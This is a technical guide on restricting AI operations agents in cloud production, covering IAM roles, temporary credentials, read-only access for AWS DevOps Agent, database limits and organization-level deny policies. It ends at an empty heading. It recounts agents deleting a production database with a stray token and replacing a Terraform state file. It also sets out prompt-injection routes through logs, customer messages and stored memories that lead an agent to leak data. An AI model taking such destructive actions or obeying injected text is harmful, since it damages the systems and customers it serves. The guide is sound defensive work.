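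Podala Narasimha describes an agent that repeatedly restarts a service when the fault is in a database. Restarting it more slowly wouldn't help. The proposed remedy is a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person after several failed repairs of the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that triggered it. These limits can also interrupt a necessary repair. If a memory leak means all 40 instances need restarting, the shop's agent stops after five and an engineer has to finish the job.

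Rate limits do little to prevent harm from a sequence of different actions. Rolling back the checkout service is usually safe, but if the previous version reads a column that yesterday's migration deleted, every order fails. Grigorev's agent also caused harm through a sequence of actions when it replaced the Terraform state file and then ran a deletion. Another agent might read a customer's message, look up order records and send an email. Each step may be acceptable alone, but together they let an attacker hide instructions in the message that make the agent email customer data to the attacker.

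An operations team can block dangerous combinations of actions that it has anticipated. For example, it can block rollbacks to versions older than the last migration, and it can prevent an agent that reads customers' messages from sending email. For combinations it has not anticipated, it can require a dry run immediately before each risky action. Google requires every system its agents use to support dry runs. A dry run helps only if a person or a program checks the result before the action goes ahead.

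## Giving the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

Once a team has decided what its agent may do, it has to issue credentials that allow only those actions. Many teams skip this step and start the agent on an engineer's computer, where it uses whatever login it finds. AWS explains that a developer who connects a coding agent to an MCP server chooses the agent's credentials in a settings file. Developers often choose their own administrator login or an existing production role.

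### Why an engineer's login is unsuitable

An agent that runs under an engineer's login has all of that engineer's permissions. She may be allowed to delete storage because she occasionally needs to and the company trusts her to recognize production data. The agent gets the same permission without her judgment. AWS therefore advises teams to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to assess how much damage that would do. The engineer's role that Kiro used in December 2025 had broader permissions than expected, and apparently nobody had assessed the potential damage beforehand.

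Sharing an engineer's login with the agent also makes the log misleading. The cloud provider records which identity made each request, so if the agent deletes a volume, the log shows the engineer's name. The team also can't easily shut the agent out during an incident, because disabling the login would lock out the engineer too.

A separate identity is of little use if the agent can switch to a human one. On AWS, a program that holds one role can sometimes assume another, and AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* warns that an agent could reach an engineer's role this way. AWS recommends tagging every agent role and refusing any request by a tagged role to assume a human one. It also recommends a separate role for each type of agent, since agents that share an identity are hard to tell apart in the log.

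### Issuing temporary credentials

Suppose the shop's cloud provider is AWS and the agent runs as a program on the shop's Kubernetes cluster. The shop issues its credentials in four steps:

1. An engineer creates a role, `agent-role-checkout`, in the production account. A role is an identity with no password or permanent key of its own. Its permissions policy lists what it may do.
2. She writes the role's trust policy, which states who may assume it. The policy names the cluster's identity provider, the service that signs tokens for programs on the cluster, and the agent's own account there. If she named only the provider, any program on the cluster could assume the role.
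3. Kubernetes gives the agent's program a signed token that identifies it. The program sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and the trust policy and returns temporary credentials. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, these last one hour by default. The program can ask for as little as 15 minutes, or for as much as the role's own maximum, which the engineer can set between 1 and 12 hours.
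4. The same request can include a session policy, which narrows the credentials for one task. They then allow only what both the role and the session policy permit, so AWS notes that a session policy can never add a right the role lacks.

The shop doesn't have to store a permanent AWS key. However, if the agent can run shell commands and read the signed token, it can repeat the third step without a session policy and get credentials for everything the role allows. A separate program, often called a credential broker, should keep the token and give the agent only the narrowed credentials. In case the broker fails, the role itself should still exclude any action the shop couldn't tolerate the agent taking.

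Off-the-shelf coding agents usually don't let users add session policies. AWS recommends creating a narrow role for these agents and selecting it before they start.

On Microsoft Azure, the equivalent is a managed identity, which obtains its own tokens and has the roles an engineer assigns to it. On Google Cloud, it is a service account. Workload Identity Federation exchanges a program's signed token for short-lived Google Cloud credentials.

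### A policy for the shop's agent

This permissions policy covers two of the production actions on the shop's list, reading the checkout logs and clearing the product-page cache:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/checkout:*"
    },
    {
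      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "cloudfront:CreateInvalidation",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:cloudfront::111122223333:distribution/SHOPEXAMPLE"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:*", "sts:AssumeRole"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`Version` gives the edition of AWS's policy language, so the shop leaves that date alone when it edits the policy. `Statement` holds the rules. The first rule allows one action, searching log entries. Its `Resource` line limits the search to the checkout logs in the Irish region (`eu-west-1`) of the shop's production account (111122223333). The asterisk at the end covers every stream of entries in those logs.

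The next rule allows the agent to clear cached pages from one distribution of CloudFront, AWS's network of caches. The last rule forbids every action in IAM, including changes to the agent's own permissions, and forbids switching from this role to another. A deny overrides any allow, so this rule still applies if a colleague later attaches a broader policy to the role. AWS also refuses anything no rule allows, so the policy has no rules for databases, volumes or backups.

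When the agent only has to investigate a fault, the broker can send the first rule as a session policy. The resulting credentials let the agent search the checkout logs but not clear the cache.

The policy leaves some of the shop's decisions to other systems. IAM does not check which pages are listed in a request to clear the cache, so the agent could clear the whole site at once. The shop's list also requires notifying someone when the agent clears the cache. IAM can't do this, so the shop needs a separate alert. Restarts are not in the policy because Kubernetes checks them against its own permissions.

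### Acting on a user's behalf

The agent's role gives it the same rights no matter who is asking. If the role could read all orders, a support worker allowed to see only her own region's orders could see the others by asking the agent. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the risk that an agent without the user's identity will return data the user shouldn't see.

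One remedy is to send the user's identity along with the agent's. AWS recommends that the agent exchange the user's login token for a new token that names them both, without ever taking over the user's credentials. The orders service can then refuse any action that either the agent or the support worker isn't allowed to take, but only if it checks both names. Microsoft (2026), in its July guidance on least privilege for AI agents, tells teams to repeat such checks in every downstream service, because a service that trusts an earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system's security.

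Acting on a user's behalf can also give an agent more rights than it had. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes how this works in Azure SRE Agent, the company's operations agent. If the agent's managed identity lacks permission for a command, the agent can ask an administrator to let it use hers. Once she agrees, it reruns the command with her credentials. In a longer investigation, the agent reuses her token for every operation in that task, so an administrator who meant to allow one restart may have given the agent her rights for later steps as well.

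| Identity the agent uses | Rights that apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's login | All of the engineer's rights | The log can't separate the agent from the engineer |
| The agent's own role | The role's rights, whoever asks | Users may obtain data they couldn't see themselves |
| The agent's role plus the user's identity | Only what both may do | A service may fail to check the user |
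| A user's credentials, lent for a task | The user's rights, within the scope of the request | An administrator may lend more than she intends |

A scheduled job runs without a user, so the shop's nightly checks have to run under the agent's own role. That role is also a sensible default for the shop's other work, but the agent should add the user's identity when it answers questions about customer data.

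Teams also need to check what ready-made permission levels allow, because their names can be misleading. Microsoft gives agents at Azure SRE Agent's "Reader" level a role that can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, Azure's unit for grouping and billing resources.

### Marking requests made through MCP servers

Some engineers will still run coding agents under their own roles. AWS (2026) made its managed MCP server generally available in May, and one of the server's tools lets an agent call any AWS API. That tool covers more than 15,000 operations by AWS's count, so allowing or blocking it by name is far too coarse.

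AWS's managed MCP servers mark the requests they pass on, and IAM policies can check for these marks with condition keys. AWS defines `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` as true when a request came through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` as the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. A policy can use the first key to stop an agent from deleting files while still letting the engineer delete them herself. AWS still used both names in July 2026. A ready-made AWS policy uses a third key, `aws:IsMcpServiceAction`, to allow all MCP service actions.

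AWS used to have separate permissions for its MCP server, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, and some teams denied these to keep agents out. AWS has since removed the permissions' effect, so denying them no longer blocks agents, and teams that relied on such a rule may not have noticed.

An agent can also avoid the marks by running an ordinary AWS command in a shell. The request goes straight to AWS under the engineer's credentials, so rules based on the marks don't apply. AWS acknowledges this and recommends limiting the role's own permissions, which restricts requests made either way, and removing the shell from agents that don't need it. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to add equivalent tags in the server's code, and they can trust the tags only as far as they trust that code.

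A rule's exact wording affects which requests it matches. According to AWS's reference, the first key is false when a person calls AWS directly, but according to its April blog post, the key is absent. A rule that denies deletion when the key is true works in both cases, but a rule that allows deletion when the key is false might never match. In March, AWS published a sample rule meant to keep agents from managing Kubernetes through the wrong MCP server. It denied any request without the expected server name, so it would also have blocked engineers, because requests from people have no server name. The April version added a condition that prevents this. The shop should test each rule once through the MCP server, once from the agent's shell and once as an engineer.

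### What a short life protects against

A 90-day key stolen at a random point in its life remains valid for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. A token found later in an old log or on a discarded laptop will almost certainly have expired. Expiry also disables credentials that everyone has forgotten, such as one a contractor left in a script.

Short-lived credentials do much less to limit the agent's own mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a token with AWS's minimum duration of 15 minutes would leave time for 100 such deletions. The agent also has a valid token whenever it is working, because the broker keeps supplying new ones, and so does an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection. In all these cases, the token's scope matters more than its duration. A token that could only change domains would not have let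 the agent delete PocketOS's database, however long it was valid.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. If a token expires during a long task, the agent may stop halfway, so the broker has to renew it. The operations team can use each renewal to check that the task is still open and refuse a new token if it isn't.

An agent should keep the same identity from task to task. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task and suggests time-limiting the agent's permissions instead. The operations team then has one name to look for in its logs and one identity to disable.

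### Removing stray credentials

Agents find stray tokens, as one did at PocketOS, because searching files is part of their normal work. An agent that has to fix a connection reads the repository to learn how the program connects, and may find a token in a test script, a settings file or an old command history. After an "access denied" message, a token with the right service's name on it looks like what the agent needs.

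An agent with its own role may still be able to use an engineer's credentials if it runs on the engineer's laptop. The AWS settings file there may list a dozen named sets of credentials, including some for production, and an agent with a shell can switch to another set by adding that set's name to a command. The agent should run on a separate machine or in a container that holds only the files and credentials it needs.

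To clean up a repository, teams run a secret scanner, a program that looks for known token formats and random-looking strings. Version control keeps every earlier version of a file, so the scanner has to search the repository's history as well as its current files, and deleting a token from a file is not enough. The team has to revoke the token at the service that issued it, after checking when it was last used and by what, because revoking it might break a nightly backup that still depends on it. The same scanner can then reject new commits that contain credentials. Scanners miss passwords that look like ordinary words, so the shop still needs its manual search of the agent's environment.

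Programs that used the old token need a replacement, ideally a temporary credential. If a service issues only long-lived tokens, the team can run a proxy program between the agent and the service. The proxy checks each of the agent's requests against a list of allowed actions and adds the token. The agent never sees the token, so it can't use it for anything else.

### When nobody knows the task in advance

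Under the principle of least privilege, an identity should have only the rights its job requires. This is hard to apply when the job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and anyone can check the list against the code. For an agent, something has to predict the right permissions from a sentence written by the user.

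Predicting permissions is harder when the user makes a second request. Suppose the agent has commented on an issue in a bug tracker, and the user now asks it to summarize the issue. The system could clear the agent's context and predict new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but discards everything the agent has learned. If it keeps the context, text that an attacker wrote in the issue may influence the prediction. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this problem open.

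*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows that a coding agent with a common type of GitHub token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would be safer for that task, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires changing code.

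Giving software only the rights it needs is an unsolved problem for ordinary programs too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed. They also cite tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, so a team can't rely on the agent to use only the rights it needs.

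AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from the log of what an agent has used. The policy leaves out permissions the agent has never used, including any it would need in a rare emergency that hasn't happened yet. If the log includes unnecessarily powerful tools, the policy will allow them. AWS also warns against adding a permission each time the agent meets an error and never removing any.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a budget for the rights an agent borrows. The agent starts with a small set of rights and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Borrowing uses up the budget, which refills over time. In their example, a right to read has a weight of 1, a right to write 3, and a right to administer 9. Borrowing also uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. The multiplier is 1/(1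 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of the combination the agent already holds. It is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses the third however much of the budget remains.

At the shop, an agent that had read customers' delivery notes and order records could not then get permission to send email. Giving up access to the orders would not change this, because the records would still be in its context. The properties stay with the session until the system discards that context.

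The model sees how much of its budget each action would use and can choose a way to do the task that uses less, but nobody yet knows whether it will. Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as an untested proposal. Its protection doesn't depend on that choice, because a separate program issues the rights and enforces both the budget and the forbidden combinations. Someone would still have to assign weights and properties to the shop's actions, and that work was a barrier in earlier schemes of this kind for human users.

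Microsoft's guidance is easier to adopt now, though it is based on advice and typical scenarios, not measurements. Microsoft advises teams to give each agent a named human owner and a written purpose, and to build roles around small tasks such as drafting a ticket. Agents should use separate roles or tools for reading and for changing things. The shop could have one role for investigating checkout faults and another for clearing the cache, and the broker would choose between them when a task begins. If a request fits neither role, a person has to decide whether the agent should do it.

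Agents' roles still tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read role for a pilot, then adds write access without redesigning the role when it wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Each addition seems reasonable by itself. Microsoft therefore recommends a new approval whenever the agent's work changes materially, and regular reviews that consider all of its permissions together.

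## Read-only production access and its risks

Teams usually let an agent diagnose problems in production before they let it do other work there, because reading a log doesn't restart a service or delete an order, and an engineer can ignore a wrong diagnosis. The team can also test the agent before letting it do more, for example by comparing its diagnoses of past incidents with the causes engineers found.

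The main benefit of read-only access is speed. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS DevOps Agent, Amazon's agent for investigating incidents, begins work as soon as an alarm or ticket arrives. An engineer woken at night may find that the agent has already proposed a cause.

### How AWS DevOps Agent gets its access

A customer starts by creating an Agent Space, which defines the AWS accounts and outside tools the agent can reach. AWS treats the Agent Space as the primary security boundary. The agent uses one IAM role for the account that holds the Agent Space and another for each additional account. Only the DevOps Agent service can assume these roles, and AWS adds conditions that tie them to the customer's Agent Spaces. Without these conditions, another AWS customer might trick the service into using the first customer's role, a weakness known as the confused deputy problem.

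Agent Spaces matter because access is not narrowed any further within them. Customers can write "skills", which are procedures for the agent to follow, but Tech Jacks Solutions points out that every skill has all the permissions of its Agent Space. A skill for database failures can therefore read resources unrelated to databases.

The role's default permissions come from a policy that AWS maintains, `AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy`. It lists hundreds of actions, nearly all of them reads, and most apply to every resource in the account. AWS adds a second limit, a session policy that the service attaches whenever the agent assumes the role. The agent's user guide calls this a permission guardrail (AWS, 2026). Because of it, the agent can't terminate servers even if a customer gives the role permission to do so.

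The guardrail blocked a write in a test that Takayama (2026), who writes for the Japanese company Classmethod, describes in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*. Takayama attached full administrator rights to the agent's role and asked the agent to count events in a log table. The agent could read the table but got an "access denied" error when writing the query result to storage.

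For Kubernetes, the agent uses a separate permission called `AmazonEKSViewPolicy`. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes it as read-only and says a customer can restrict it to particular namespaces, which are sections of a cluster. The policy lets the agent inspect the checkout instances and their recent events. It doesn't give access to Kubernetes Secret objects, but passwords are often stored in ordinary settings too.

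Both limits have loosened. Takayama counted nine versions of the managed policy between 26 March and 2 July 2026, and the last two only added permissions. AWS applies each new version to every role that uses the policy. On 5 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, AWS widened the guardrail to allow every action in its general read-only policy, plus data decryption. Customers still have to add these extra permissions to the role, but a careless addition now exposes much more.

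### The write abilities added in August 2026

In June 2026, AWS's security page said the agent's tools couldn't change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. On 25 August, AWS added "directed actions", which are off by default and let the agent change resources when a user explicitly asks.

*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026) describes how these operations work. An administrator registers a separate role for changes and then turns the feature on. AWS's ready-made policy for that role allows almost everything outside nine identity and account services. However, a person must approve each change, and the agent then receives credentials for only that operation, which must be on AWS's list of supported actions. Even with approval, the agent will not delete resources, alter permissions boundaries (which cap a role's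 rights) or pass a role to another service.

In Takayama's first trial, the agent proposed reopening a blocked database connection. The role allowed the change, but the service blocked it because it was not on AWS's list. In another trial, the agent restored a missing network route after Takayama clicked "Approve".

A team that wants a read-only agent should leave directed actions off and check the agent's other connections. Since May 2026, customers have been able to connect GitHub with write access. They can also connect up to 500 outside tools through MCP servers, and AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that those tools are read-only.

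### A narrow role for the shop

The shop could set up the agent as follows:

1. Create an Agent Space for production and connect only the production account. Staging gets its own.
2. Write a policy for the role instead of using AWS's managed one. It allows reading the checkout logs, error rates and the status of servers and databases, all in the Irish region. Later additions to AWS's policy then have no effect until an engineer copies them.
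3. Grant the Kubernetes view policy for the checkout service's namespace only.
4. Connect GitHub as read-only, add no MCP servers, and leave directed actions off.

AWS gives sample policies that limit the role by service, resource name, tag or region. One allows the agent to list only servers tagged "production". Amazon's server-listing action has not traditionally supported tag conditions, so under this policy the agent may not be able to list any servers. The shop should test both that permitted reads work and that forbidden ones fail.

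### Secrets and personal data

Programs may write sensitive data to logs, such as a customer's address in a checkout error or a password in a failed login. AWS states that DevOps Agent does not filter personal information when it summarizes its findings, so an address in a log can reappear in an investigation report and then in a chat channel. AWS advises customers to remove personal information before storing the logs.

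AWS stores the data in the Agent Space's region but may process it elsewhere in the same geographic area, or anywhere in the world for Agent Spaces in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo. A company's own rules restricting data to certain regions don't prevent this. The shop's data would stay within the European Union, and AWS says it doesn't train models on that data.

Read-only access can also expose passwords stored in configuration. The managed policy in AWS's user guide lets the agent see that secrets exist in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and tokens, but not read them. However, the agent can read stored parameters and the settings of Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand), and developers often put passwords in both.

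An agent with read-only access can gain write access if it can read a password. For example, if it finds the checkout service's database password in a function's settings, it could change orders using any tool that accepts a password. The agent's role would still look read-only to anyone reviewing its IAM policy. The shop should move such passwords to Secrets Manager and replace the old ones, since copies may remain in logs. It should also deny the agent the actions that return function settings and parameters.

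Denying a whole action can withhold useful information along with the secret. Masking keeps the record but hides the sensitive part, for instance by replacing `anna@example.com` with `customer-4821`. If the same customer always gets the same replacement, the agent can still see that one person's orders failed six times.

IAM allows or denies requests but doesn't edit responses. As hoop.dev's *Least privilege access for AI coding agents on AWS* explains, masking sensitive data therefore requires something that can read the response, such as a gateway between the agent and the service. The company sells such gateways, but the technical point is sound. For logs, AWS can mask recognized types of data itself, showing the originals only to readers with a separate permission. Both approaches rely on pattern matching and miss some passwords, as secret scanners do, so keeping sensitive data out of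 the logs is more reliable.

### Instructions in logs, tags and tickets

Prompt injections can arrive in suppliers' error messages and in the tags that employees put on cloud resources, as well as in customers' delivery notes. AWS warns specifically about logs and resource tags, and about authorized users who can edit them.

The strongest of the safeguards AWS lists is that the agent has few tools that can write, which limits the damage even when an injection succeeds. AWS also says it uses models with "AI Safety Level 3" protections, including classifiers that detect injections. Anthropic designed that standard mainly to prevent weapons misuse and the theft of its models, so the label is weak evidence of how the agent handles a malicious log entry. AWS's security page gives no detection rate.

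AWS also asks customers to connect only sources whose data they trust. An online shop can't fully comply, because its logs record what strangers do. It can reduce the risk by logging an order number and an error code instead of the customer's text. Where engineers need the text, the checkout service can write it to a separate log that the agent's role can't read.

An injection may also outlast the investigation that it occurs in. DevOps Agent has stored memories of earlier investigations since June 2026, including recurring causes of particular alarms, so a planted false cause could plausibly influence the next diagnosis. People can also add material to the runbooks that the agent consults, and AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* lists separate rights to create and edit them. The shop should restrict those rights to a few engineers and review the stored memories after any suspicious incident.

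### Ways for data to leave

An agent that can't change production may still be able to send information out of it. Anyone with access to a ticket, support case or chat message can read what the agent writes there, and MCP tools can also send data out. Even a request to read a web page can leak data, because the agent may include it in the URL, which the site's owner can see.

DevOps Agent has an optional sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write and run code. By default, the sandbox can connect only to AWS's own services, but customers can add other destinations to an allowlist. The shop should keep that list empty until an investigation requires an entry. It should also send the agent's tickets to a queue that only employees can see. If an outside supplier needs a ticket, an engineer can read it before forwarding it.

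The danger is greatest when several ordinary permissions combine. For example, an outsider may be able to get text into the checkout log, while the agent can read a password in a function's settings and open tickets in a queue that an outside contractor also uses.

Each of these might pass a security review on its own. Malicious log text can do little if the agent has no secrets to reveal and no way to send them. Leaving a password readable is poor practice, but the agent has no particular reason to publish it without outside influence. Opening tickets is useful. Together, they let an outsider use log text to get the agent to copy the password into a ticket, which the outsider could then read with a contractor's account. The agent never makes a change that a read-only policy would block.

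This leak requires untrusted input, sensitive data and an exit, so removing any one of them prevents it. The shop can't easily remove the untrusted text, because the agent needs the log to diagnose anything. Masking the password is the best remedy because it also protects against other leaks, but the shop should also close the ticket queue to outsiders to protect data that masking missed. Parkinson and colleagues would have a program refuse this combination, and the reviewer has to look for it across all the agent's connections, not in one policy at a time.

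### Queries that slow the database

A query can harm a live database without changing it. If an agent searches every past order for a phrase in the delivery notes, the database may have to read the entire table, which can slow it down while customers are trying to pay. An engineer who notices the slowdown cancels her query, but an agent may respond to a timeout by trying a slightly different version.

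According to AWS's change log, DevOps Agent has since May 2026 stopped and tried another approach when it repeats an identical call. Since June, it has also been able to switch to Athena, a service that queries stored files, when a search of very large logs times out. In Takayama's July test, an Athena query ran for 68.5 seconds and scanned 6.25 GB before failing to save its result. The query did not slow a production database, because Athena reads files in storage, but an equally large query on the orders database could.

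Teams usually prevent this with a read replica, a second copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the original. The agent's queries then use the replica's capacity instead of the capacity the checkout needs. The shop should reserve a replica for the agent, because if the website read from the same one, the agent's queries would still slow the site for customers.

A replica runs slightly behind the original database. If a shop takes two orders per second, a 30-second delay means the newest 60 orders are missing, and an agent that doesn't know about the delay may report that the shop is losing orders. The agent's query tool should return the current delay along with the results. A replica also contains the same personal data as the original, so it needs the same restrictions.

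Suppose the orders database runs on PostgreSQL. An engineer could create the agent's account like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, status, error_code, created_at)
  ON orders TO agent_reader;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL FUNCTIONS IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
```

The first command limits the account to two connections at once. The next lets it read only four columns of the orders table, so a query for names or addresses fails. Unlike masking, this field-level denial doesn't depend on recognizing what an address looks like.

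The third command stops queries after five seconds, but an agent that writes its own SQL can raise that limit. So the shop needs a query tool that accepts only one `SELECT` statement at a time and cancels slow queries itself. The tool can also cap the number of rows it returns, which limits how much customer data enters the model's context.

### Reads that change something

The last command in the example deals with functions. A PostgreSQL function can run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. If a function called `cancel_stale_orders()` is set up this way, a read-only account can cancel orders by running `SELECT cancel_stale_orders()`. PostgreSQL lets every account call new functions by default, and a filter that checks for the word `SELECT` would let this command through.

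The command removes that default right from existing functions. The engineer first has to find out which programs rely on the right and grant them access by name, or the checkout may stop working. Functions created later need the same treatment. Running the agent's queries on a replica adds protection because the replica rejects changes to its own data, including changes made inside a function. However, a function could still connect to another system and change something there.

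Reads in other services can also have side effects. Receiving a message from a queue usually hides it from other programs for a while, so an agent that inspects waiting payments could delay them. AWS's managed policy avoids this by letting the agent read a queue's settings but not its messages. Some internal web pages also trigger an action when a program opens them. Before adding any read to the agent's role, an engineer should check the service's documentation for side effects.

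### Confident but wrong diagnoses

None of these restrictions help when the agent correctly reads permitted data and draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose the shop releases a new checkout version at 14:00 and payments begin to fail at 14:02. The agent blames the release, and an engineer rolls it back. If an outage at the payment provider caused the failures, the rollback won't fix them, and the ten minutes it takes could mean another 1,200 lost orders.

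An agent may also retrieve the wrong data for the question. If it searches logs from the wrong hour, for example, it can quote real errors that have nothing to do with the incident. In May 2026, AWS gave DevOps Agent a dedicated tool for calculating the times used in log searches, so that results would match the period the user asked for, and corrected its handling of time zones.

AWS warns that if an agent's access role is too narrow, the agent may miss causes in supporting systems such as networks. It may then settle on the best explanation it can find in the systems it can see. Every diagnosis should therefore list the reads the system refused, along with the queries and time ranges behind each claim.

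The engineer can then look for evidence that distinguishes the likely causes. During the rollout, some of the 40 instances still run the old version. If those instances fail as often as the new ones, the release probably isn't the cause. This check is faster than a rollback and does not rely on the agent's account of its own reasoning.

A diagnosis can also reach another agent before it reaches a person. In a walkthrough on its developer blog, AWS gives DevOps Agent's repair plan to the coding agent Kiro as a prompt. Kiro runs unattended with permission to write files and use a shell, and a developer reviews the resulting change. The review protects production from a bad repair, but it happens after Kiro has acted on the plan. If a malicious log entry shaped the plan, its text has already reached an agent with broader tools. It would be safer for a person to read the diagnosis before Kiro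 starts, and for Kiro to run without production credentials.

### Testing that access is read-only

A reviewer can't establish that an account is read-only from its name or even from its policy. A February 2026 edition of AWS's sample policy for DevOps Agent operators contained two misspelled action names. A misspelling in a rule that grants permission withholds the intended right, but in a rule that denies permission it would fail to block the action.

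The reviewer should therefore attempt real writes, using disposable resources created for the purpose:

| Attempt | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Search the checkout logs | Works |
| Upload an empty file to a test storage bucket | Denied |
| Stop a spare server | Denied |
| Delete a disposable Kubernetes instance, or open a shell in it | Denied |
| Insert a row into an empty test table | Denied |
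| Use `SELECT` to call a test function that inserts a row | Denied, and no row appears |
| Change the agent's own permissions or assume another role | Denied |
| Read a fake password from Secrets Manager, stored parameters, function settings and Kubernetes settings | Denied or masked in all four |
| Search for an invented customer's email address in the logs | Masked or absent |
| Run a query that sleeps for 30 seconds | Stopped at the five-second limit |
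| Send a harmless marker to a web address the shop controls | Nothing arrives |
| Investigate a test log entry that asks for a ticket with a particular title | No such ticket |

A failed write is evidence of read-only access only if the permission system denied it. An error such as "File not found" might just mean that the reviewer mistyped the name. She should repeat each write with an identity that is allowed to make it, to confirm that the attempt would have worked with permission.

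The reviewer also needs to test the role separately from the agent. The role of Takayama's agent was far too broad, but the agent would have passed the upload test even with administrator rights, because AWS's guardrail blocked the write. Only AWS's service can assume the agent's role, so she can attach the same policies to a test role and run the attempts from there. She then asks the agent to make the same attempts, which also tests the guardrail and the connected tools.

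The injection test gives weaker evidence than the others, because a model may ignore an instruction once and follow it the next time. An agent that obeyed injected instructions 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing twenty trials in a row. A failure is reason enough for the shop to fix something at once, but a pass does not justify opening the ticket queue to outsiders.

The shop should run the other tests every night and whenever it connects a new tool. AWS changed the agent's permissions several times over the summer of 2026, so a test run in June would not have covered the guardrail that applied in August.

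## Organization-level rules that bind every credential

The shop has narrowed the agent's own role and tried to keep other credentials out of its reach. If the agent still finds an engineer's administrator token, the narrow role no longer helps, because AWS authorizes a request based on the credential that signed it. PocketOS lost its database through a stray token. An organization-level guardrail limits what an agent can do with such a token, because it is a rule imposed above individual cloud accounts that limits every identity in them, whatever its own permissions.

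On AWS, a company can join its accounts into an organization. It sets the rules from one of them, the management account. The others are member accounts, which the company can group into organizational units (OUs). The shop's production, staging and backup accounts are all member accounts.

### How AWS decides on a request

AWS refuses every request by default, except those from an account's root user, its original all-powerful login. It first looks through all the policies that apply for an explicit deny, which settles the matter. If there is none, AWS (2025) checks for permission in this order:

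1. the resource control policies (RCPs) that cover the resource
2. the service control policies (SCPs) that cover the identity's account
3. the identity's own policy, or a policy attached to the resource
4. the identity's permissions boundary, if it has one
5. the session policy, if the credentials came with one

An SCP limits what the identities in an account can do but grants no permissions. AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that an action needs an allow at every level, from the top of the organization through each OU to the account itself. AWS provides this allow by attaching a policy called `FullAWSAccess` at each level. Most companies can leave that policy in place and add denies, since a deny at any level covers every account below. AWS's *Get more out of service control policies in a multi-account environment* recommends explicit denies in most cases, because a broad allow can undo the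 effect of a narrower one.

A permissions boundary limits the permissions of a single role or user. If the shop put one on the agent's role, a colleague who later attached a broad policy to that role would do less harm, but the boundary would not restrict an engineer's token. When a resource's policy grants access directly to a role's session in the same account, AWS allows the request even if the boundary leaves the action out, unless the boundary explicitly denies it.

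### A rule for the production account

The orders database runs on RDS, AWS's managed database service. The shop attaches this SCP to the production account, alongside `FullAWSAccess`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
        "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
        "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup",
        "backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint",
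        "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
        "cloudtrail:DeleteTrail",
        "cloudtrail:StopLogging",
        "logs:DeleteLogGroup",
        "logs:DeleteLogStream"
      ],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "ArnNotLike": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/recovery"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
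        "iam:DeleteRole",
        "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
        "iam:DetachRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePolicy",
        "iam:DeleteRolePolicy",
        "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/recovery"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "organizations:LeaveOrganization",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement forbids deleting databases, backups, encryption keys and audit logs, or switching off CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests. It includes keys because nobody can read an encrypted backup once its key is gone. The condition exempts only the `recovery` role. A role's requests come from temporary sessions, but AWS sets `aws:PrincipalArn` to the role's own name, so the condition works for every session.

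The second statement stops an administrator from changing who may use the recovery role or what it may do. The third prevents the account from leaving the organization, which would remove the SCP. AWS publishes sample guardrails that also exempt one named role and protect it.

An organization can use a service control policy (SCP) to deny deletion to every role except one, so it doesn't have to recognize which requests come from an agent. AWS also offers an SCP that denies every action made through its managed MCP servers, but an agent with a shell can avoid it.

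### Three requests to delete the orders database

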